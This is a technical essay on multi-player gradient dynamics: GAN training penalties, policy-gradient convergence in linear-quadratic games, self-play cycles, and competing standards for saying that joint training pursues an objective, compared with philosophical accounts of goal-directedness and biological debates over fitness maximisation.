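One penalty was not enough in practice. Huang and colleagues trained a small network on StackedMNIST, a dataset with 1,000 equally common kinds of image. The last column of the table shows how much the frequencies of these kinds in the generated images differ from those in the data.

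| Loss | Penalties | Kinds of image produced | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | R₁ | Training diverged | – |
| Paired | R₁ | Training diverged | – |
| Original | R₁ and R₂ | 693 | 0.927 |
| Paired | R₁ and R₂ | 1,000 | 0.078 |

Training with the paired loss and R₁ alone still failed at values of γ from 0.1 to 100. Huang and colleagues explain that early in training, the artificial images are far from the real ones, so a penalty on real images does little to control the discriminator's slope on artificial images. That slope grew explosively in the failed runs. The local theorem is still correct, but it did not apply because training never got close enough to the equilibrium.

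The failure also depends on the network. A stripped-down version of StyleGAN2, an earlier GAN, trained stably on photographs of faces with R₁ alone.

R3GAN reached a Fréchet inception distance of 2.75 on these faces, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2. This measure compares the statistics of real and generated images, and lower is better. In a series of shorter runs, the new loss lowered the distance from 12.46 to 11.65, and changes to the network then lowered it to 7.05. The network changes accounted for most of this improvement, but Huang and colleagues argue that the new loss made them possible. Later in 2025, *Beyond Data Scarcity Optimizing R3GAN for Medical Image Generation from Small Datasets* used R3GAN to generate images of embryos.

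Adversarial losses also help speed up diffusion models. In distillation, a student network learns to produce in one or a few steps what a diffusion model, the teacher, produces in many. Some methods train the student both to match the teacher and to fool a discriminator.

We can add such a teacher to the Dirac-GAN. If the teacher produces the correct number, 0, matching it adds ½μθ² to the generator's loss, where μ is the weight on matching. S becomes diag(μ, γ), so the potential part now moves the generator to the data even without the rotation. If the teacher produces 0.2 instead, the matching term pulls the generator toward 0.2 while the discriminator pushes it toward the data. The equilibrium then depends on the strengths of the two terms.

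### Players that learn policies

Linear-quadratic games are a simple test case for reinforcement learning with several players. The players act on a shared system whose state z changes by a linear rule, and each tries to minimize a loss that is quadratic in the state and in its own actions. Player i takes the action −Kᵢz, and training adjusts the matrix Kᵢ. With only one player, gradient descent on this matrix converges to the best policy.

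*Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games* (Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues, 2019) shows that this guarantee fails with several players, even close to an equilibrium. The problem differs from the one Berard and colleagues found in GANs because here, much as in Markov potential games, a zero gradient means that a player already has its best policy against the others. Every fixed point is therefore a Nash equilibrium, provided that the starting states vary in every direction. But if J at the equilibrium has some eigenvalues with positive real parts and others with negative ones, players who start at a random point nearby almost surely fail to converge to it.

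To see how often this happens, Mazumdar and colleagues generated two-player games with two state variables and two parameters per player. They drew 1,000 random versions of the system for each choice of costs and controls, found an equilibrium of each game, and computed the eigenvalues of J there. Between 0% and 25% of the games had an equilibrium that training would avoid, depending on the settings. The share was highest when the cost of acting was 0.01 for the first player and about 0.35 for the second.

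The paper's results for the low end are hard to reconcile. When b, which controls how the second player's action affects the first state variable, is 0, the paper reports at least 5% for every cost setting tested. But at one of those settings, it also reports finding no such games for b between −0.5 and 0.5, a range that includes 0.

These percentages come from eigenvalues at the equilibrium, so we can't use them to determine where training goes instead. The players could, for example, converge to a second equilibrium. Mazumdar and colleagues ran training in only two of the games, starting within 0.25 of the equilibrium and using a step size of 0.05. In both, the players approached a limit cycle, and their average parameters did not converge to the equilibrium.

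| Game | Eigenvalues of J at the equilibrium | Result of training |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10.88, 2.02, −0.21, −0.06 | Limit cycle |
| Second | 9.76, 0.54, −0.01 ± 0.08i | Limit cycle |

All the eigenvalues of the first game are real, so training does not spiral near the equilibrium. Because the eigenvalues are also all different, training there is approximately steepest descent on a saddle-shaped function under some metric. The cycle comes from the way ξ curves farther from the equilibrium. Training can therefore cycle elsewhere even when the eigenvalues at a fixed point are real. It can also converge when they are imaginary.

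Full conflict between the players is safer than partial conflict. In a two-player zero-sum game, the interaction terms in S cancel, leaving only each player's own second derivatives. At a Nash equilibrium these can't have negative eigenvalues, so J can't have an eigenvalue with a negative real part. When the players' interests are only partly opposed, some interaction terms remain in S and can push the players away from the equilibrium.

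Convergence from farther away may require changing how the players train. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient for Sequential Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2019) studies zero-sum games in which one player leads and the other follows. It proves convergence to the Nash equilibrium if the leader uses natural gradient steps, which take the geometry of the policies into account. If the follower always makes its best response, the leader's loss depends only on the leader's parameters, so the leader can descend a single function. The account of GANs as minimising a divergence relies on the same idea.

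### Self-play

In self-play, a network learns by playing against a copy of itself. A simple version has two interchangeable roles and a zero-sum loss ℓ(w, w′), where w and w′ are the parameters of the network and its copy. Each update changes w while holding w′ fixed, then sets w′ to the new w.

Exchanging the players reverses the sign of the loss, so the matrix of mixed derivatives in w and w′ is antisymmetric when w = w′. The matrix of second derivatives in w alone is symmetric. S is therefore the curvature of the network's loss against a fixed opponent, and A is the effect of changes in the opponent.

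For example, if w = (a, b) and ℓ = ab′ − ba′, then ξ = (b, −a) and the network's parameters circle the origin forever. The network's loss against its current copy is always zero, as in any game of this kind, so the self-play score cannot show whether the network is improving. Testing the network against a fixed set of opponents would reveal the movement, because its loss against any opponent not at the origin rises and falls on each circuit.

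We can measure S and A in a large network without writing out all of J. We multiply J and its transpose by a chosen direction, which takes about as much computation as a few extra gradient calculations. Half the sum of the two products is S applied to that direction, and half the difference is A applied to it. This is harder in reinforcement learning because the losses are averages over sampled play, and Letcher and colleagues note that second-order terms are difficult to estimate there.

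The eigenvalue measurements in *The Numerics of GANs* and those by Berard, Mazumdar and their colleagues date from 2017 to 2019 and cover image generators, small artificial datasets and control problems with four parameters. None of them involves language models, so we cannot infer from them how strong rotation is when language models train by self-play.

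## Competing standards for saying that joint training pursues an objective

With a gradient penalty, the Dirac-GAN reaches its equilibrium from any starting point, although its players have no exact potential. Some researchers would say that such training has no objective. Others would count any function that decreases during training as an objective, and some philosophers doubt that even ordinary gradient descent pursues a goal.

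### Requiring a shared potential

Under the strictest standard, joint training has an objective only if ξ is the gradient of a single function. Letcher and colleagues lean toward this standard when they write that "since there is no single objective, there is no way to measure progress".

Unlike some functions that merely decrease during training, a potential can be derived from the losses before training starts and lets us predict how the players respond when we intervene. If we hold the second Cournot firm's output at 6, for example, the first firm moves to 3, which is where the potential P is highest when q₂ = 6. In the spiral game, with losses ½x² + xy and 0.05y² − xy, the squared distance from the origin falls along every path. But if we hold y at 2, x goes to −2, whereas minimizing the squared distance would put it at 0.

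No function gets all such responses right in the spiral game. Suppose the players go from (1, 2) to (−1, 2), (−1, −2), (1, −2) and back to (1, 2), one at a time. Each move lowers the mover's own loss by 4, so a function that fell with every such move would have to keep falling all the way round. (Ordinal potentials do predict these responses when they exist, so the advantage is not confined to exact potentials.)

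A single learner that uses momentum is a problem for the strict view. Momentum is a common variant of gradient descent in which each step partly continues the previous one. The learner's position and velocity together can spiral toward the minimum of its loss, like those of a ball rolling with friction in a bowl. It therefore fails the gradient test, yet few people would deny that it is minimising its loss.

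The penalised Dirac-GAN behaves in exactly this way near its equilibrium. If we write v for −½ψ, the training equations become

dθ/dt = v, dv/dt = −¼θ − γv.

These equations describe a ball with friction γ in the bowl θ²/8. If a single learner can turn and still count as pursuing an objective, so should the GAN. The GAN differs from the single learner in that θ²/8 is neither player's loss, but P is neither firm's profit, so excluding the GAN for this reason would exclude the Cournot firms too.

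Players can also measure progress in some games that have no potential. In the spiral game, H falls along every path, and the players can compute it from gradients they already have. Letcher and colleagues' remark applies better to the game with losses xy and −xy, where H stays constant and the players get no closer to the equilibrium.

### Ratings and cycles between agents

Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) raise a similar worry in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* about agents that compete in games such as poker. They say that when results are cyclic, as in rock-paper-scissors, "there is no longer a clear objective". We want the agents to get stronger, but it is unclear which opponents they should get better at beating.

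A function M(v, w) describes a game by giving the advantage of an agent with parameters v over one with parameters w. The advantage changes sign when the agents swap places. A game is transitive if each agent has a rating f and M(v, w) = f(v) − f(w). Training against any fixed opponent then leads to the same best agent. A game is cyclic if each agent's advantage averages to zero over the population.

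Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every such game is the sum of a transitive and a cyclic game. In a finite population of equally weighted agents, each agent's rating is its average result against the whole population, including a tie against itself. Suppose agent A beats B by 2, B beats C by 2, and A beats C by 1. The ratings of A, B and C are then 1, 0 and −1.

| Match | Advantage | Difference in ratings | Cyclic remainder |
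|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B against C | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C against A | −1 | −2 | 1 |

*Principal Trade-off Analysis* (2022) describes this as a Helmholtz–Hodge decomposition of the table of results. The arithmetic is the same as for the 2×2 games, where we divided the total gain around a square equally among its four sides. Here we divide the total of 3 equally among the matches, which gives each a cyclic part of 1.

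But the decomposition divides a table of results between agents, and says nothing directly about how an agent's parameters move in training. Suppose each agent has one parameter between −1 and 1, and

M(v, w) = (w − v)(1 + 3vw).

Every agent's advantage averages to zero over all opponents, so the game is purely cyclic. For instance, the agent at 0 beats the agent at 1 by 1, the agent at −1 beats the agent at 0 by 1, and the agent at 1 beats the agent at −1 by 4.

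In self-play, an agent improves against its current copy by lowering v, which falls at the rate 1 + 3v². This is gradient descent on v + v³, so training passes the gradient and descent tests. As v falls from 1 to −1, the agent always beats the version just before it, but at −1 it loses to its original version by 4. Training can therefore have a potential even when the table is cyclic, and a potential doesn't ensure that the agent gets stronger overall.

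The decomposition also depends on which agents are in the population. If the parameters range only from 0 to 1, the agent with the lower parameter always wins and the game looks like a simple contest of strength. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that an agent that seems dominated may belong to a cycle we have only partly observed. They exclude GANs because the generator and discriminator cannot exchange roles.

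They still want an objective, and propose growing a population that covers the different ways to play and measuring the population's performance instead of a single agent's. In two games about allocating limited resources, two algorithms based on this idea greatly outperformed self-play. The complaint is therefore narrower than the strict view, because a designer can still define something to improve even when cyclic results leave no single best agent to aim for.

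### Accepting any function that falls

A more permissive standard counts any Lyapunov function as an objective. Its main advantage is that it doesn't depend on units. Stretching an axis can create or remove a potential, but a function that decreases along every path still does so after a change of coordinates. Such a function also rules out cycles, and most people who ask about progress want to know whether training is advancing, not whether it takes the steepest route.

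Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2018), in *Game Dynamics as the Meaning of a Game*, take this idea furthest. Conley's theorem says that every dynamical system on a compact space has a complete Lyapunov function, which decreases along every trajectory outside the chain-recurrent set. If we treat that set as the destination, they say, "every game is a potential game". But in matching pennies under the replicator equation, the whole square of mixed strategies is chain recurrent, so the function is constant and gives the players nothing to pursue.

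Strict Lyapunov functions for the same training dynamics can rank settings differently. In the spiral game, both H and x² + 1.5y² fall along every path. H is 1 at (1, 0) and about 0.5 at (0, 1), so (0, 1) is the better setting under H. The other function is 1 at (1, 0) and 1.5 at (0, 1), so (1, 0) is better under that function. When training leads from one setting to another, every strict Lyapunov function is lower at the later setting. Otherwise the rankings may differ, as they do for (1, 0) and (0, 1), so choosing a function adds a preference that the training dynamics do not determine.

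Another objection is that we may find the function only once we know where training ends. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, describe an extreme case for finite games, in which the dynamics move straight toward a chosen Nash equilibrium from every starting point. The distance to that equilibrium is a Lyapunov function, but we must already know the equilibrium to define the dynamics.

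We could therefore require a function that is easy to compute at each point without knowing where the dynamics will end up. H meets this requirement in the spiral game, but Biggar and colleagues prove that a general method of this kind is unlikely to exist. Suppose one update rule reached a Nash equilibrium in every finite game, and both the rule and its Lyapunov function were computable in polynomial time at each step. We could then find equilibria by local search, repeatedly taking a step that improves a score until no step improves it.

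That would make PPAD, the class of problems reducible to finding a Nash equilibrium, equal to CLS, the class of PPAD problems that also reduce to local search. Researchers generally believe the two classes differ. The result doesn't limit the total number of steps, so it applies even to a very slow rule.

Defenders of the permissive view can reply that potentials are just as ambiguous if we can choose the metric. Suppose two players have losses ½x² and ½y², and each follows gradient descent on its own loss. Under the Euclidean metric, their joint movement is steepest descent on the potential ½(x² + y²). If the metric multiplies squared lengths along the axes by positive constants a and b, the same movement is steepest descent on ½(ax² + by²). The movement alone therefore does not determine how much the players care about x compared with y.

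If the metric may also vary from point to point, the 2012 theorem on Lyapunov functions implies that any dynamics passing the descent test also pass the gradient test away from fixed points. Proponents of the strict view can respond by fixing the metric in advance, for example from the learning rates. But then the argument that training has a potential depends partly on the justification for that metric.

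### Accepting equilibrium on average

Players with losses xy and −xy circle the equilibrium forever, but their average position approaches it. The average may be what matters for players who collect a payoff at every moment. Each player's loss averages zero over a circuit, the same as its loss at the equilibrium.

More general results also favour averages. The guarantee about coarse correlated equilibria holds for no-regret learning in any finite game, not just harmonic games, a classic result that Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues cite. Czechowski and Piliouras (2023) give conditions under which follow-the-regularized-leader achieves an average total payoff at least as high as that of a Nash equilibrium.

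Papadimitriou and Piliouras object that someone who runs an experiment should care about actual outcomes, not their time average. This is especially relevant to training, since we usually stop at some point and use the parameters we have then. On the circle of radius 1, the time average of x is zero, but the average distance of x from zero is about 0.64.

Averages can also hide cycles and chaos. In the quartic game with a limit cycle, the average position converges to a point that is not an equilibrium.

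Low regret is also better evidence that each player pursues its own objective than that the pair pursues a joint one. The regret bound in the bilinear game holds against any opponent, even one that moves at random, so it is not evidence that the two players share an objective.

### Treating the dynamics as the outcome

Papadimitriou and Piliouras think game theory has overemphasized equilibria. They compare a game to an experiment whose outcomes are the points to which play keeps returning, even after small disturbances. In a coordination game under the replicator equation, the outcomes are the two stable pure equilibria. The mixed equilibrium is not an outcome, because players reach it only from exceptional starting points. In matching pennies, every point is an outcome.

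This approach gives sensible answers in several earlier cases. The outcome is (4, 4) in the Cournot game and the limit cycle in the quartic game. The shared loss xy has no outcome on the unbounded plane, because almost every path escapes to infinity.

Part of the motivation is that Nash equilibria cannot always be where the dynamics end up. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023), in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, prove that for some finite games, no dynamics has a chain-recurrent set equal to the set of Nash equilibria. Their 2022 preprint, *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, uses a variant of rock-paper-scissors whose equilibria form a six-sided loop. If the loop attracted every starting point in the required sense, it would share certain topological properties with the whole space of mixed strategies. It doesn't, because the loop has a hole and the space has none, so trajectories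 from some starting points must stay away from the loop.

A rule can bring every path to an equilibrium and still fail the theorem's standard, which requires every chain recurrent point to be an equilibrium. One such rule moves the players straight toward a chosen equilibrium on the loop but stops at any equilibrium it meets. A series of arbitrarily small jumps along the loop can carry the players far from the chosen equilibrium, and another small jump off the loop lets the rule carry them straight back. The points on that straight path are therefore chain recurrent but are not equilibria.

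Biggar and colleagues therefore call the original theorem somewhat unsatisfying, because it relies on both this demanding standard and a degenerate game, one with numerical coincidences in its payoffs. They conjecture that the real obstacle is computational, and that if a rule converged in every game and took polynomial time to compute at each point, then P would equal PPAD and we could find Nash equilibria efficiently. They haven't proved this, and they show that a common style of proof is unlikely to work.

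For approximate equilibria, the impossibility does not depend on exact coincidences, because the 2022 preprint proves it for a set of games with positive measure. In these games, no dynamics converge, in the required sense, to strategies from which no player could gain more than ε by changing strategy alone. The result covers ε up to about 0.09, with payoffs between 0 and 1. These theorems assume that the next move depends only on the current strategies, with no memory or randomness. Some random rules do converge to approximate equilibria.

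For larger games, Papadimitriou and Piliouras propose a simpler object than the full dynamics. They draw an arrow from one pure outcome to another whenever a single player would gain by switching from the first to the second. A group of outcomes is a sink if you can follow arrows from any member to any other and no arrow leads out of the group. They assign probabilities to the arrows within each sink and call the result a Markov–Conley chain. A noisy version of exponential weights almost surely ends up in one of these sinks.

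In the 2×2 game with gains 3, 1, −1 and 1, the only sink is the equilibrium (Bottom, Right), and the replicator equation also converges there. With gains 3.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, all four outcomes form one sink. A Markov chain that follows each available arrow with equal probability cycles through them and spends half its time at outcomes where the column player plays Right. Under the replicator equation, the column player plays Right about 97% of the time on average. The results differ because the arrows show the direction of each gain but not its size. Papadimitriou and Piliouras allow other transition probabilities and leave the choice open.

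The main limitation of this view for our question is that the outcome training reaches need not be a good one. The Cournot firms end up at (4, 4), but both would earn more at (3, 3). Describing what training does is enough for prediction, but a designer who treats the players as a "means to an end" also needs a standard for judging the result. *α-Rank* evaluates agents using evolutionary dynamics, and its standard is the time a population spends at each outcome.

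### When even a potential is not enough

A ball that settles at the bottom of a bowl returns there after a push, but most people would not say that it has a goal. A definition of goal-directedness that includes the ball lets in too much, which philosophers call the problem of overbreadth. This is a concern for all the mathematical standards above, because ordinary gradient descent on a bowl-shaped function meets every one of them.

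Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, measure two typical features of goal-directed behaviour instead of trying to define it. Persistence is how much more often something moves toward its goal after a disturbance than it would by chance. Plasticity concerns reaching the goal from different starting points, and depends on how much longer the path is than a straight line. Lee and McShea apply the measures to bacteria following a chemical and a person following heat, and say that the measures also work in more abstract spaces.

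Joint training can score well on persistence but badly on plasticity. With losses ½x² + 10xy and ½y² − 10xy, the players get closer to the origin at every moment, so their persistence is perfect. But their path is about 10 times the straight-line distance, so their plasticity is poor. Symplectic gradient adjustment with λ = 0.1 cuts the path to about 1.3 times that distance, which makes training more goal-directed by these measures.

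These measures also depend on the choice of distance. With losses ½x² + xy and −0.05y² − xy, the players move closer to the origin in Euclidean distance from about 80% of directions, compared with 50% for random movement. If we use x² + xy + y² as the squared distance instead, they move closer from every direction.

Lee and McShea also assume that the goal stays roughly in place. This holds for the pair of players, whose fixed point is the origin, but not for each player separately. The first player's loss, ½x² + xy, is minimized at x = −y, so that player's target moves whenever y changes.

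Lee and McShea say that the measures cannot be used to decide whether something counts as goal-directed. Other accounts depend on how the behaviour comes about. Ernest Nagel required a goal-directed system to have several parts that respond to each other to correct a deviation. The ball in the bowl lacks such parts, but the penalised Dirac-GAN seems to have them, since an error in the generator changes the discriminator, which then corrects the generator. Two players with losses ½x² and ½y² have a potential but never respond to each other, so by Nagel's criterion the GAN could be goal-directed even though their game is not. The Cournot firms also respond to each other, so the criterion depends on whether the players interact, not on whether A is zero.

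Ernst Mayr called a process goal-directed only if an internal program guides it. All joint training on a computer follows a program, but the program for ordinary training contains the separate losses, not their potential. Consensus optimization adds a descent step on H to the program, so Mayr's criterion gives a better reason to call H an objective there than in ordinary training.

Daniel Dennett's intentional stance is more permissive. It treats something as a rational agent if ascribing beliefs and goals to it helps predict its behaviour. Treating P as the goal meets this standard fairly well in the Cournot game, since P predicts where the firms settle and how one responds when we hold the other fixed. In the spiral game, the squared distance predicts the end point and the recovery from a push, but not the response when we hold a player fixed.

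We predict that response better by treating each player as an agent with its own loss, though these agents would be shortsighted because neither anticipates the other's next move. The intentional stance can therefore be useful for predicting each player even when it isn't useful for treating the two together as a single agent.

### The same dispute about fitness

Biologists have argued over a similar question for decades. In the 1930s, Sewall Wright pictured natural selection as pushing a population uphill on a landscape whose height is average fitness. He was right in the simplest models, where fitness depends on a single gene and stays constant, mating is random, and genes affect only survival. In continuous time, the frequency of each variant of the gene in these models follows the replicator equation, with fitness in place of payoff.

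A pair of variants has the same fitness whichever parent supplied each one, so the fitness matrix is symmetric and selection follows the gradient of half the average fitness under the Shahshahani metric. *Wright's Adaptive Landscape, Fisher's Fundamental Theorem* says that even where hill-climbing holds, the population doesn't usually take the steepest route. That is true with ordinary distances, but not under the Shahshahani metric in this model.

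Natural selection can fail to increase average fitness even when fitness depends on only two genes. Birch (2016), in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, cites a 1964 model by Moran in which average fitness falls and the population stops far from any fitness peak. Moran took this to discredit the idea of an adaptive landscape.

Inheritance can lower average fitness. Suppose, for example, that organisms with one copy of each gene have fitness 1 if they carry AB or ab, and ½ if they carry Ab or aB. A population with equal numbers of AB and ab has average fitness 1. If they mate at random and the genes recombine freely, a quarter of their offspring carry Ab or aB, so average fitness drops to 0.875.

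It can also fail when an organism's fitness depends on how common the other types are. Suppose a fraction q of a population is selfish, with fitness 4 − 3q, and the rest are cooperative, with fitness 3 − 3q. The selfish type is always fitter by 1, so q rises toward 1. As q goes from 0 to 1, average fitness, 3 − 2q, falls from 3 to 1. Selection still increases one quantity, q, much as the Cournot firms increase P while their total profit falls.

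An effect that adds the same amount to everyone's fitness is the counterpart of a dummy term here. If such an effect added 4q, q would change exactly as before, but average fitness would rise from 3 to 5. We therefore cannot tell from the changing frequencies alone whether a population is becoming fitter.

A population can even settle where fitness is lowest. Suppose a rare mutant with trait m has an advantage of ½m² − 2mr + 3r²/2 over residents with trait r. Small mutations toward zero succeed, so the residents evolve toward r = 0. Every mutant then has an advantage of ½m² over them. Stable training can also leave a player at a maximum of its own loss, but the mechanism in the spiral variant is different because it relies on rotation, which is impossible with a single trait.

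Birch distinguishes several claims people make when they say that selection maximises fitness. Three have close counterparts in joint training if we treat the total loss as negative average fitness.

| Claim about selection | Counterpart in joint training | Earlier case where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| A population is stable exactly when its average fitness is highest | Training is stable exactly where the total loss is lowest | The Cournot equilibrium (4, 4) |
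| Selection reliably raises average fitness | Training reliably lowers the total loss | Cournot firms moving from (3, 3) to (4, 4) |
| A population is stable exactly when every organism has the fittest phenotype available to it | Training is stable exactly where no player can do better alone | The origin when both losses are xy |

In *Fitness Maximization* (2017), Birch argues that none of the four principles he distinguishes entails any of the others, so each needs its own argument.

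On the modern reading, R. A. Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection is exactly true but covers only the part of the change in average fitness due directly to changes in gene frequencies. It therefore gives weaker support than it seems to for the general claim that selection raises fitness. Grafen defends this partial change as a simple and robust idea that Fisher explained badly. Birch denies that the theorem establishes a biologically meaningful tendency to maximise fitness.

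A similar result in differentiable games supports Birch's caution. The changes in loss that players cause by their own movement sum to −‖ξ‖², which is never positive. This holds in every differentiable game, including the one with losses xy and −xy, where the players circle forever. A partial change can therefore always indicate improvement even when the process as a whole makes none. Birch suggests looking instead for principles that hold under stated conditions, then checking whether a particular trait evolved under those conditions.
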